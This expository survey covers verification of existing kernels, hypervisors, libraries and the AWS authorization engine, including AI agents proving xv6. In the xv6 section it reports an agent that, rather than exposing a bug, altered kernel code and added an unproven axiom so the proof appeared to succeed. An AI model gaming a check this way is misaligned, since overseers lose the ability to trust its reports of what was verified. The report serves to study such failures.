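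The Hyper-V team also had to deal with optimisations that a team designing for proof might have avoided. Processors keep recently used address translations in a small cache, and Hyper-V has to imitate this cache for each virtual machine. Simple methods can slow some workloads by 50% or more, so its programmers had written a large algorithm with dozens of tricks that exploit the cache's loose rules. To reason about this algorithm, the researchers had to build what Cohen and colleagues describe as the first accurate formal models of that part of the processor.

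The PikeOS team started with functions that involved no concurrency or special hardware. They then verified one simple system call from top to bottom, translating its PowerPC assembly into C code that simulates the processor. Later they verified calls that other threads can interrupt, along with parts of the memory manager and the scheduler. They considered only the single-processor configuration. The verified code came to several thousand lines, including annotations. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the project left the Hyper-V proofs incomplete.

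For part of the PikeOS memory manager, the engineers wrote five lines of annotation for each line of code. Baumann and colleagues report a maximum of three lines of annotation per line of code for Hyper-V. These ratios leave out the proof steps that the solver found automatically, so they are not directly comparable to the ratio for seL4, where the proof was more than twenty times as long as the code.

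PikeOS's extensive documentation was of limited use for writing contracts. According to the reference manual, one system call sets the current thread's priority and returns the priority it had before. Suppose a thread with priority 10 makes this call to raise its priority to 20. Another thread can interrupt the call and change the first thread's priority to 15 before the kernel has recorded the old value. The call then returns 15, although the priority was 10 when the thread made the call. The manual does not mention this possibility, but a formal specification must cover it, so the engineer has to decide what "before" means.

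The PikeOS developers had kept each function simple so that the code would be easy to maintain and certify, so the verification team had little trouble with complicated algorithms. The team struggled more with the many small functions that worked on the same data. If a function's postcondition is too weak, the engineers can't prove its callers correct, and if it is too strong, they struggle to prove the function itself. Changing one contract therefore meant changing others. The right description of a data structure also depended on how the rest of the kernel used it, which was hard to discover without the original developers.

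Meanwhile, PikeOS kept changing. The team at first copied every change into the version they were verifying, but this took too much time away from the proof, so they later froze their copy. Anyone who wanted a guarantee for the current product would then have had to update all the annotations at once.

Baumann and colleagues considered the tools powerful enough for complex concurrent systems. They concluded that the bottleneck had become specification, which included the contracts and invariants inside the system as well as the requirements for the whole. Their evidence is experience with one kernel, not a measurement of how the hours were spent, but the unfinished work on Hyper-V is consistent with their conclusion.

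### A Unix-like kernel proved without a redesign

In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, computer scientists at MIT, used AI agents to prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. It runs on several processor cores, allows interrupts while kernel code is running, and contains its own device drivers and a file system that has to survive power failures. seL4's designers kept nearly all of these features out of their kernel or its proof.

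The main theorem is about the compiled kernel, a file of 8,725 machine instructions, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base. It covers the kernel running on a mathematical model of an eight-core RISC-V computer. The model loads the kernel file into memory at every power-on, and its disk initially holds the files that ship with xv6. In every execution of this model, the kernel maintains all its invariants, regardless of the order in which cores and devices act and interrupts and power failures occur. Therefore, no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent through crashes.

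A further theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program. The theorem applies to five commands and to combinations of them, including combinations that use files saved before a reboot. It doesn't guarantee the output if the user does something else, such as overwriting the program that reads the commands, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

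Both theorems are safety properties, which restrict what the system may do without requiring it to do anything. A computer that never printed a character would satisfy the theorem about output, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to ordinary test runs to show that xv6 does respond. They did not prove liveness, such as a guarantee that every program eventually makes progress. They also did not prove non-interference, which would mean that one program cannot learn another's secrets through the kernel. The seL4 proofs are stronger in both respects, since they show that every kernel call finishes and, on some processors, that information does not leak except through timing.

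The trusted computing base includes the theorem prover Rocq, the script that converts the kernel file into Rocq's language, and the hardware model. The processor model comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich added the memory, devices and power failures. Their memory model allows less reordering of writes than the standard does, so the theorem may not apply to every RISC-V chip. They compared the model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 discrepancies across 77 test cases. Many were harmless, but one was serious because their model disk carried out requests strictly in order and the emulator's disk did not. They corrected the model and repaired the driver's proof.

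The proof handles concurrency with a form of logic in which each piece of memory has an owner at every point. Data that several cores share belongs to a lock. Code that takes the lock owns the data temporarily and must restore the lock's invariant before releasing the lock, so the proof can follow one core at a time instead of covering every possible interleaving. The logic also exposes locking mistakes. One kernel function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock, and its proof failed because the function did not own the data it was about to write.

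The work uncovered 13 bugs, of which ten were in the kernel and one was in the search program grep. The other two were in the processor model and in the tool that translates it for another prover. Several of the kernel bugs would be hard to find by testing:

- **Stale instructions.** RISC-V processors may keep old instructions in a cache after the memory behind them has changed. The kernel did not clear this cache before starting a new program, so the processor could have run leftovers of an earlier one.
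- **A wrong default.** The developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which starts with one hardware feature switched on. The standard has it switched off, and the kernel could not handle the resulting interruptions.
- **A misdirected kill.** A request to kill process 0 marked an unused slot, so a future program would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's invariants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it when they tried to write down what the call should do.

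Apart from fixing the bugs, they changed little. They made the kernel's debugging messages respect locks, removed a command that listed running processes without locking them, handled the case where process numbers run out, and deleted a few redundant checks. They also added a sandbox for running untrusted programs, so that they could prove something about it. Elsewhere they made the proof fit the code, even where the code was correct for a subtle reason.

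### What the agents did, and where they failed

The project took 102 days, including the time to build the logical framework. The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines, of which the agents wrote nearly 1.3 million and other tools generated the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and the agents ran for 2,153 hours in total. These counts are slightly low because about 9% of the session records are missing.

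The flat-rate AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and rented computers were extra. The agents processed 174 billion tokens of input, most of it repeated text that the provider had stored. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that input would have cost about $17,000. If both researchers worked on nothing else for the whole period, the human labour was a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. However, the two projects proved different properties, and the xv6 proof relied on a logic and a processor model that other people had spent years developing.

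The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at finding the abstractions that make specifications manageable. In the file system, for example, they described what every operation did to individual disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. The proofs succeeded after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the agents define files, directories and a file system as abstract objects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to work out much of the concurrency reasoning themselves, particularly which function owns which data and when.

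When a goal was vague, an agent could spend days producing lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to it. One agent, asked to prove that the kernel can safely run any user program, began listing the instructions such a program might contain and the possible contents of its memory. The researchers blame these failures on their own incomplete understanding of the problem. Each time, they stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts.

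Two other failures are more worrying, because the agents appeared to have succeeded. One agent was working on the function that allocates a new file record and had not noticed a bug in that function. To complete the proof, it altered the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. The project's automatic builds guard against added axioms by listing those the main theorem depends on.

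Such a list would not have exposed the other problem. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete before filing the notes away. It replied that the work on crash safety was unfinished. The crash safety theorem had a proof, but it assumed a fresh disk after every reboot, so it did not apply to a disk that had been through a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

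To rule out such mistakes, a reader has to check what the theorem means. For the theorem about console output, that requires reading 4,627 lines of definitions, plus the 21,000 lines of the standard processor model. The 4,627 lines are a tiny fraction of the proof, but they are more than two thirds as long as the kernel itself.

Updating the proofs after code changes took much less work than it had for seL4. The theorem is about machine instructions, so even a small edit to the source breaks many proofs by moving addresses throughout the kernel. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, an agent took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proofs. The longest repair took 12.2 hours and followed an update that added a check to the code, which also changed its specification.

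Most of these repairs were mechanical, so they are not comparable to the seL4 team's work on reply capabilities, which disturbed central invariants and took a person-year. Changes to specifications and invariants were also the slowest part of the xv6 project. When the researchers adopted a more realistic model of memory, one agent spent about two days revising its plan for the disk buffers without success. Two other agents then reviewed the plan about ten times in a few hours and found deep flaws in it, and the first agent completed the proof in about two hours. Invariants still determine how long a change takes, but in this project it took days instead of months.

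### Whether kernels still need to be designed for proof

As Kaashoek and Zeldovich observe, teams designed or redesigned most earlier verified kernels to make them easier to verify. seL4 is one example. Hyperkernel and similar systems restrict the kernel's design so much that a solver can check it without human guidance, but they have no concurrency. The xv6 proof refutes the strong version of the older view, that a kernel with ordinary concurrency is infeasible to verify unless its designers prepare for the proof.

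It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. The logic behind the proof dates from 2015 and did not exist when the PikeOS and Hyper-V teams were working. Nobody has tried the proof with this logic but without agents. But human engineers would be unlikely to maintain a proof about machine instructions that runs to more than a million lines and breaks whenever somebody recompiles the kernel.

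xv6 is also a favourable case. Its authors wrote it for students to read, so it is short and avoids the optimisations that made Hyper-V difficult. Kaashoek is one of those authors. When the code was ambiguous, the people doing the proof could decide what it was supposed to do, whereas the PikeOS team had to consult a manual. They could also remove a debugging command that got in the way, which a company with customers might not be able to do.

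Larger systems are also harder to verify. The agents wrote about 725,000 lines of specification and proof about the kernel alone, or 109 for each line of its code. At the same rate, Hyper-V as it was in 2009 would need more than 11 million lines, and probably more still, because a larger system has more functions that can break each invariant. Agents can produce that much proof, but it will probably be harder to find people who understand a large system well enough to supply the abstractions and notice when a theorem is empty. For a small kernel whose authors are available, it now seems possible to prove some properties even if the kernel wasn't designed for proof, though designing for proof still seems to reduce the work and help establish stronger properties such as confidentiality.

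### Larger and messier code

The largest efforts on existing code have avoided the specification bottleneck by proving simpler properties. Volunteers and companies have been verifying the standard library of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors but not those in code marked "unsafe". The number of handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered a small fraction of the library, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Engineers then built a tool that calls each eligible function with every possible input at once and checks for errors. It needs no changes to the source code and covered roughly ten times as much of the library as the handwritten contracts.

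In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, called OSS-Verify. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

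Nobody wrote specifications for these libraries, so OSS-Verify uses the fuzz harnesses that many open-source projects already have. These are short programs that pass a fuzzer's data to the library. OSS-Verify compiles the library and its harness into one program and automatically generates the theorem that this program does not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the patched version. The researchers audit these patches, and the scoring penalises them so that Claude has no incentive to make a program safe by removing functionality.

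Claude completed this for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes that fuzzing is unlikely to generate. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, and it was possible because a precise description of the format already existed.

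Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification because it usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. In their example, a library opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the remaining data, but mistakenly limits it to the total size. The harness opens the block, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the remaining data and the total are the same size, so the harness never crashes and the theorem is true. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block will read 16 bytes past the end.

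The example is artificial, and Lim and colleagues do not report a bug of this kind in any library that Claude had verified. The objection is still sound, because the theorem covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than working out how to prove it. The PikeOS team had reached a similar conclusion fourteen years earlier.

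Their remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of calls to make, in any order the library permits. A proof about such a harness would apply to every program that uses the library correctly. AI agents work out the permitted orders from the code and documentation, and the researchers check the results by hand. As with `read_u32`, somebody still has to decide which uses are legitimate.

Lim and colleagues have published harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. They expect the proofs to be harder than those in OSS-Verify because they must cover call sequences of any length and data that persists between calls. This requires invariants, which are largely unnecessary for a single fixed sequence of calls. OSS-Verify is also limited to single-threaded programs, so it does not yet address concurrency, which took up much of the work on Hyper-V and xv6.

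## Dividing an existing system so that a small part carries the guarantee

A team that can't prove a large program correct may still be able to limit the harm the program can do by partitioning it. If every action that could violate a property must pass through a small verified component, and no other code can alter or bypass that component, the property holds even when an attacker controls everything else. The gate in front of the division function was a simple case of this.

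In an ordinary program, any function can write to memory that another function relies on, so a check in one place gives little protection against a fault elsewhere. Partitioning therefore needs a layer beneath the program to keep its parts separate, and the seL4 kernel is a natural choice because of the proofs about it. A designer decides which components may exchange messages or share memory, and seL4's capabilities enforce the decision. The seL4 team also proved authority confinement, which means that no component can ever gain more authority than the designer's policy gives it. Engineers can therefore reason about the system as a diagram of components and the connections between them, knowing that an attacker who takes over one component can use only the connections that lead out of it.

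### Retrofitting a helicopter

The best-known example comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe the helicopter's two computers in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The flight computer controlled the aircraft with about 20,000 lines of C. The mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux to communicate with the ground station and manage a camera.

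Boeing had designed this software for safety, not security. In 2013, DARPA hired a red team, professional testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team broke in within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components, and could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by members of the seL4 team, explains how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software. It calls the process a "seismic security retrofit", by analogy with strengthening old buildings against earthquakes, and describes it in four somewhat simplified steps.

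The engineers began by putting the whole mission application and its copy of Linux into one virtual machine on top of seL4, to get the old software running on a kernel that can support several compartments. This step alone adds no security. The camera software and the ground-station link still share one Linux system, so an intruder who gets into either can attack the other and send the flight computer the same commands as before. seL4 protects whatever is outside the virtual machine, but nothing important has moved out yet.

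Next, they split the application into separate virtual machines, each running part of the original code. One handled communication with the ground station and another handled camera-based navigation, while a small separate component gave both access to the network. The channels between these parts had to be as narrow as possible, because an attacker inside a part can misuse any message it can send. Finer divisions give stronger isolation but slow the system down and take more re-engineering. The divisions usually follow the existing architecture, and where it does not separate things well, engineers have to redesign it.

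In the third step, the engineers rewrote the critical parts as native components, which run directly on seL4 without a guest operating system. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management functions in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, and they assumed that attackers could break into it.

Finally, they assessed the whole system based on its architecture and the assurance available for each part. The network component, for example, was still ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could alter or inject packets, but the ground station encrypts and authenticates its commands, so a forged command would fail the check before it reached the flight computer. The network code therefore doesn't have to be correct for the property "only authorised commands reach the flight computer" to hold.

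An architecture diagram of a few boxes corresponds to tens of thousands of objects and capabilities inside seL4, and one mistake in configuring them could open a path between components that the diagram does not show. The seL4 team's component framework, CAmkES, generates the configuration from a description of the architecture. It also generates an Isabelle proof that the configuration allows the same connections between components as the description.

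### What the attackers were given

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reports that the red team had six weeks to attack the modified helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera's partition, with full administrator rights over its virtual machine, as though they had already broken into its copy of Linux. Even with this access and all the code and documentation, the team could not break out of the partition.

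In February 2017, the programme tested the helicopter against two cyberattacks in flight, with a safety pilot on board. One attack came from a compromised maintenance device in the USB socket normally used for data logging. The device injected a virus that tried to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. The other attack started in the camera software and tried to change the helicopter's waypoints to send it into airspace off limits for the test. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

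Giving the attackers access to the camera partition made the test much more informative because they started inside Linux and attacked the isolation directly. If they had started outside and failed to break into Linux in six weeks, they might only have been unlucky. In its final report, the red team said it had found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components and described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack".

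The proofs' contribution is harder to determine. The tests compared the original software with a version in which engineers had changed many things at once, including the authentication, the programming language and the division into parts. An unverified hypervisor might also have contained these particular attacks. The published accounts also come mainly from people who built or funded the system.

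### The informal links

The argument for the helicopter's security was a chain of proofs, tests and judgement. The seL4 team had theorems about the kernel and about the generated configuration, but the step from these to the security of the whole mission computer remained informal. Several other links were weaker than a proof about the running code:

- The proofs about generated communication code covered remote procedure calls, which let one component call a function in another, but not the framework's other kinds of connection.
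- The proof that the system starts in the right configuration was about a precise model of the start-up program, not its code.
- The tool that built the final software from the architecture model was mostly unverified.
- Ivory prevents memory errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the mission manager makes the right decisions.
- The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, because of its hardware. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

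The requirements also left out some attacks. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, so an attacker who steals that user's identity can give the same commands. Software also cannot stop anyone from jamming the radio, so the team could only specify how the helicopter should behave when it loses contact.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* calls a theorem about the whole system feasible but does not prove one. Researchers at Columbia University have come closer to such a theorem, though for a different system and a narrower property.

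### A verified core inside Linux's hypervisor

KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, and cloud providers use it to run many customers' virtual machines on the same computer. KVM and the parts of Linux it depends on have more than two million lines of code, and an attacker who controls KVM may be able to read or change every customer's data. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues divided the version for Arm processors into a small core, KCore, and a much larger set of services, KServ, which includes Linux itself. They verified KCore and assumed that an attacker might control KServ. They call this approach microverification and the resulting system SeKVM.

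KCore runs at a higher processor privilege level than KServ. It controls the page tables that determine which physical memory KServ and each virtual machine can access. When a virtual machine needs more memory, KServ selects a page. KCore checks that the page doesn't belong to another virtual machine, removes it from KServ's page table, and then gives it to the virtual machine. KCore overwrites the page with zeros before returning it to KServ.

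Choosing pages well requires a lot of complicated code, but checking a proposed page requires very little. KServ can therefore manage memory that it cannot read. KCore also protects a virtual machine's processor register values by saving them in its own memory before KServ runs, and it restricts the memory that hardware devices can reach.

| Part of SeKVM | Lines |
|---|---|
| Existing KVM code modified outside the core | 1,500 |
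| KCore, excluding its cryptographic library | 3,800 |
| Existing KVM code included in KCore | 500 |
| Cryptographic library, already verified by others | 10,100 |
| Specifications and proofs in Coq (the theorem prover now called Rocq) | 32,700 |

The retrofit took one person-year and the Coq development took two. Basic hypervisor operations needed 17% to 28% more processor cycles than in the original KVM. The effect on real applications was smaller, and most ran less than 10% slower than on the same hardware without a hypervisor. The slowdown was largest for sending large amounts of data over a network, because the virtual machine had to call KCore to share each packet with KServ.

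Only about an eighth of KCore came from KVM. Li and colleagues wrote most of the rest for this purpose and arranged it in 34 layers, with functions in each layer able to call only functions in lower layers. They replaced a recursive routine with a loop because their proof method did not support recursion. The system is a retrofit, but most of its verified core is new code structured to suit the proof. The same is true of the helicopter's rewritten components. DARPA credits part of the progress in formal methods to a decision to develop code and proof together instead of trying to verify existing code. Partitioning lets engineers develop a few thousand lines this way while keeping the other two million.

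This division also makes maintenance easier, because the security theorem holds for any implementation of KServ. Developers can change KServ without repeating the proof, provided KCore and its interface stay the same. The PikeOS team, by contrast, had to freeze the code they were verifying. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports verified versions for two releases of Linux, 4.18 and 5.4, and uses a more detailed model of the hardware, including its caches.

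### The confidentiality and integrity theorem

The theorem establishes noninterference among the virtual machines and KServ, a property the xv6 proof did not cover. For a machine state *σ* and one of these parties *p*, let V(*σ*, *p*) be the part of the state that is private to *p*, such as its registers and the contents of its memory. Two states *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> are indistinguishable to *p* if V(*σ*<sub>1</sub>, *p*) = V(*σ*<sub>2</sub>, *p*).

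Li and colleagues proved two properties for every virtual machine *p*:

- **Confidentiality.** Take any other party *q* and two states that are indistinguishable to *q*. If *p* takes a step from each state, the resulting states are still indistinguishable to *q*.
- **Integrity.** Take two states that are indistinguishable to *p*. If KServ or another virtual machine takes a step from each, the resulting states are still indistinguishable to *p*.

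For example, suppose a virtual machine writes different values to its private memory in two runs. KServ's part of the state is the same in both runs, so KServ cannot learn which value the virtual machine wrote. A "step" here runs from one point at which a party is active to the next, so it can include many events.

Taken strictly, these properties would rule out ordinary networking. A virtual machine may encrypt a secret and pass the result to KServ to send, and the encrypted data changes with the secret. In the proof, Li and colleagues therefore replace deliberately released data with values from a "data oracle", a function that depends only on the state of the party reading the data. The theorem then covers unintended flows of information but still lets a virtual machine share memory, communicate with emulated devices and request changes to its power state. Whether the shared data is safe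 to release depends on the virtual machine and its encryption.

Proving that KCore's code refined its specification was not enough, because the specification itself could be insecure. The researchers found most of the bugs when they tried to prove noninterference. One bug was that when KServ offered a virtual machine a two-megabyte block of memory, KCore checked the ownership of only the first of its 512 pages, so KServ might have kept access to some of the others. Some of the bugs were in the implementation the group had used for an earlier published system.

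Concurrency created another difficulty. A function might take a lock, map the wrong page into a virtual machine, correct the mistake and release the lock. Earlier refinement methods could treat all this as one indivisible operation with the right result. But the processor's memory hardware ignores software locks, so the virtual machine, running on another core, could read the wrong page before the correction, and that page might contain another customer's data. Li and colleagues had to develop a stricter form of refinement, in which the specification must include every intermediate value that another core could observe.

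The trusted computing base includes the compiler, Coq and the hardware model. The proofs about C, assembly and the cryptographic library are not combined into a single proof, and the theorem does not cover leaks through timing and other side channels. The theorem still connects a security property of the whole hypervisor to the code that enforces it, a connection the helicopter project made only informally.

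### Where returns diminish

Both projects chose properties that an architecture can enforce by controlling which components can access what. The helicopter's camera partition shows the limit of this approach. Software in that partition cannot read the cryptographic keys, change the mission manager's memory or send commands straight to the flight computer. But it has to send camera information to the mission manager, and an attacker who controls the partition can send false information.

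The mission manager checks this data and can reject a malformed message. But the camera software could report a clear path where there is an obstacle, in a well-formed message. No component would have exceeded its authority, so the isolation theorem would still hold. If the helicopter's safety depends on that report, the camera, its drivers and the image-recognition software all belong to the trusted computing base, and engineers would have to establish that they work correctly. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that returns diminish when a property depends on too many trusted components or very large ones. It gives the same warning about architectures that change while the system is running.

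SeKVM has a similar limit. KServ emulates some of the devices that virtual machines use and can give the machines false readings. The theorem allows this because a data oracle can return any value. KServ also decides when each virtual machine runs, so an attacker could stop one without violating confidentiality or integrity.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider how seemingly harmless commands could make a drone fail. Isolation and authentication establish where a command came from, but not whether it is safe to carry out in the current conditions.

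Engineers can sometimes get around the limit by checking a large component's output. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a surveillance drone built in a later DARPA programme. The team ran its legacy flight planner unmodified in a Linux virtual machine. A filter passed on only well-formed plans, and a monitor raised an alert if a plan entered a forbidden zone or left a permitted one. The team's tools generated components like these from formal specifications, along with proofs that the compiled code met the specifications.

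With such a monitor, engineers can detect plans that enter forbidden zones, and they don't have to prove anything about the planner. But a plan can stay inside the permitted area and still be dangerous for other reasons. The method needs a precise description of bad output and a small component that can recognise it using information the attacker does not control. These requirements also matter for proposals to place gatekeepers around AI systems.

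### From demonstrations to military programmes

DARPA has since tried to make partitioning usable by engineers who are not proof specialists. For a demonstration on CH-47F helicopter avionics, Cofer and colleagues gave their tools to product engineers with no experience of formal methods. The engineers added a secure gateway between the aircraft's existing network and wireless tablets. With the researchers' help on the specifications, they finished on time and within budget, but they had to write the network adapters by hand. The demonstration ran in a laboratory, on hardware for which nobody had yet updated the seL4 proofs. It is therefore better evidence that ordinary engineers can use the tools than that they can obtain a complete guarantee with them.

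A newer programme, PROVERS, had an early result in September 2025. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that a company's unmodified drone software ran in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission involving several drones. The software needs more than one processor core, but seL4's support for multiple cores was still under development, so two of the applications ran outside the seL4 machine as part of the simulation.

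This is close to the first step of the helicopter retrofit. The virtual machine has only one external interface, which gives attackers fewer ways in. But an intruder who got through would be in the same compartment as the main mission functions. The team planned to add firewalls, a behaviour monitor and a separate virtual machine for new functions.

By 2026, other teams were dividing systems more gradually. The seL4 Foundation's summit programme includes a project by DornerWorks to put legacy satellite software into a virtual machine and move its applications out one at a time. The satellite's developers would have a working system at every stage and could leave less critical code in the virtual machine. Engineers at Galois verified an existing network driver written in C, because a tight schedule and budget made the newer methods for writing verified drivers less attractive. They replaced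 its calls to seL4 with simplified versions that had minimal specifications. This approach combines partitioning with post-hoc verification and may suit components that are small but expensive to replace.

The cost of such retrofits is poorly documented. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that its approach can cost less than traditional testing, but the US military is still collecting evidence. In *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation, Shull (2026) counts more than 20 cases in which DARPA's formal-methods technology moved into military acquisition programmes. A 2025 assessment of one product found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, though Shull gives no figures.

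More systematic evidence should come from a set of pilot projects that runs until 2028. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, each will last about two years and measure the cost, time and expertise needed, as well as the improvement in resilience. The Air Force is retrofitting the MQ-9 Reaper drone as one of them. DARPA says the team chose it partly because the technical barriers were lower, so a more difficult system may cost more to retrofit.

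Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program* reports that, in a related funding scheme, DARPA offered to pay for red-team attacks before and after a retrofit. This would extend the most useful comparison from HACMS to other systems. In May 2026, however, Shull was still asking industry how the government should write the requirements for such an upgrade and how it would know whether the work had succeeded.

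## Replacing a component with one written to be proved

Much of the verified code in the helicopter and in SeKVM was new, because it was easier to prove correct than the old code. Replacement applies this idea to a whole component and leaves the surrounding system unchanged.

Engineers first write a specification of what the old component does, including its undocumented behaviour. Next they build the new component and prove that it meets the specification. They then run both versions on the same inputs, ideally real traffic, investigate every difference, and switch to the new component when the differences stop. The proof shows only that the new component meets the specification, so the evidence that the specification matches the old component comes mostly from testing.

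### The AWS authorization engine

When a program asks an AWS service to read a file or start a machine, an authorization engine decides whether to allow it. More than 200 services together call this engine over a billion times per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS replaced the engine with a verified version.

The engine takes a customer's policies and a request, and allows the request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The rule is simple, but policies can contain wildcards, dates and internet addresses, and the Java code had been in use for about a decade. By 2019, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change, even an optimisation, would not alter its decisions for some existing customer.

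The team first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the available tools, including KeY, worked poorly with its complex error handling and with data that the program modifies in place. The team also wanted a specification that they could both run against the old engine and prove theorems about, and the tools' specification language was not flexible enough for that. So they decided to write a new engine in Dafny and translate it into Java.

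### Recovering the specification

The engineers worked out the specification from the Java code and from internal and public documentation. Dafny could not yet compile to Java, so they wrote a temporary version in Scala, which took two months and came to about 1,100 lines. This let them test the specification against the old engine before proving anything.

A random request almost never matches a random policy, so the engine would deny it immediately and most of the code would go untested. The engineers instead wrote generators that produced matching policies and requests. After about three person-months, the tests covered 83% of instructions and had exposed 13 differences from the old engine, which the team corrected.

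They also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including that an explicit denial overrides any permission, as AWS documents, and that two consecutive stars in a wildcard pattern mean the same as one. They could test whether the specification agreed with the old engine, and the lemmas let them check that it also matched what customers and engineers believed about the engine. A failed proof could have revealed a mistake in the specification or unexpected behavior in the old code.

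### Proving and translating the new engine

The specification is written for clarity, and some of it is very slow. When its definition of wildcard matching reaches a star, it tries both dropping the star and skipping a character of the text, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The new engine uses a loop whose running time grows at most with the square of the input's length. The engineers proved that the loop returns the same answer as the specification for every pattern and text. This one function took 220 lines of Dafny, half of which are only there to help the prover.

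They did the same for every other function. The implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification, proof and library descriptions together have almost five times as many.

An automatic solver finds most of the proof steps in Dafny, but it can fail after a change unrelated to the proof. At one stage, most updates to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The engineers made the proofs more robust by hiding definitions from the solver except where it needed them. This increased the proof text in the string-processing module from 300 lines to 1,100, but the number of fragile proof obligations across the project fell from 41 to 4. A higher ratio of proof to code can therefore mean less maintenance.

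The operators of the old engine were not Dafny experts, but they had to review the new engine and debug it in production. Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read, so the team wrote their own compiler, which handles a restricted part of Dafny and produces Java that looks handwritten. Nobody has proved this compiler correct, and random testing found several bugs in it. It is part of the trusted computing base, along with 1,557 lines that describe how Java's standard library behaves.

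### Comparing the engines on real traffic

Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine as a shadow, sending it real requests but not acting on its answers. The engineers first compared the two engines on 0.1% of samples and gradually increased this to 100%. They found seven more differences, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification.

One difference was that the old engine included milliseconds when comparing dates and the new one did not. The engineers had left them out to simplify the specification and proofs, because policy changes can take seconds to spread through AWS anyway. Suppose a policy permits access before 12:00:00.5 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.2. The old engine allows the request, but an engine that ignores milliseconds treats the two times as equal and denies it. The proof could not have caught this difference, because the new engine met its specification.

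The eighth shadow version agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> samples. At a billion calls per second, that is about twelve days of traffic, so the engineers could easily have missed a difference that occurs once a month. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and ran the old one as a shadow for another month. AWS found no differences and turned the old engine off.

The new engine is about three times as fast, and response times fell by 65% on average across all services. Chakarov and colleagues say the proofs let them optimise the code with confidence, and they never observed a wrong answer caused by an optimisation. But a careful rewrite of the decade-old code might have been faster even without proofs. Nobody built an unverified version for comparison, so the proofs' contribution to the speed is unknown.

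The project took four years, with effort split evenly among the compiler, testing, and the engine with its specification and proofs. Chakarov and colleagues do not give a total in person-years, but their article has 38 authors, for an engine of 3,303 lines of Java. Since the switch, the team has been able to change the engine quickly, because they can prove that an optimisation still meets the specification or that a new specification is compatible with the old one.

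### Two components designed for proof

In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai argue that proofs can be worth a large investment for critical security boundaries such as authorization and virtualization. AWS has built components of both kinds that were designed for proof from the start. Developers can use the Cedar language to write access policies for their own applications, and the Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

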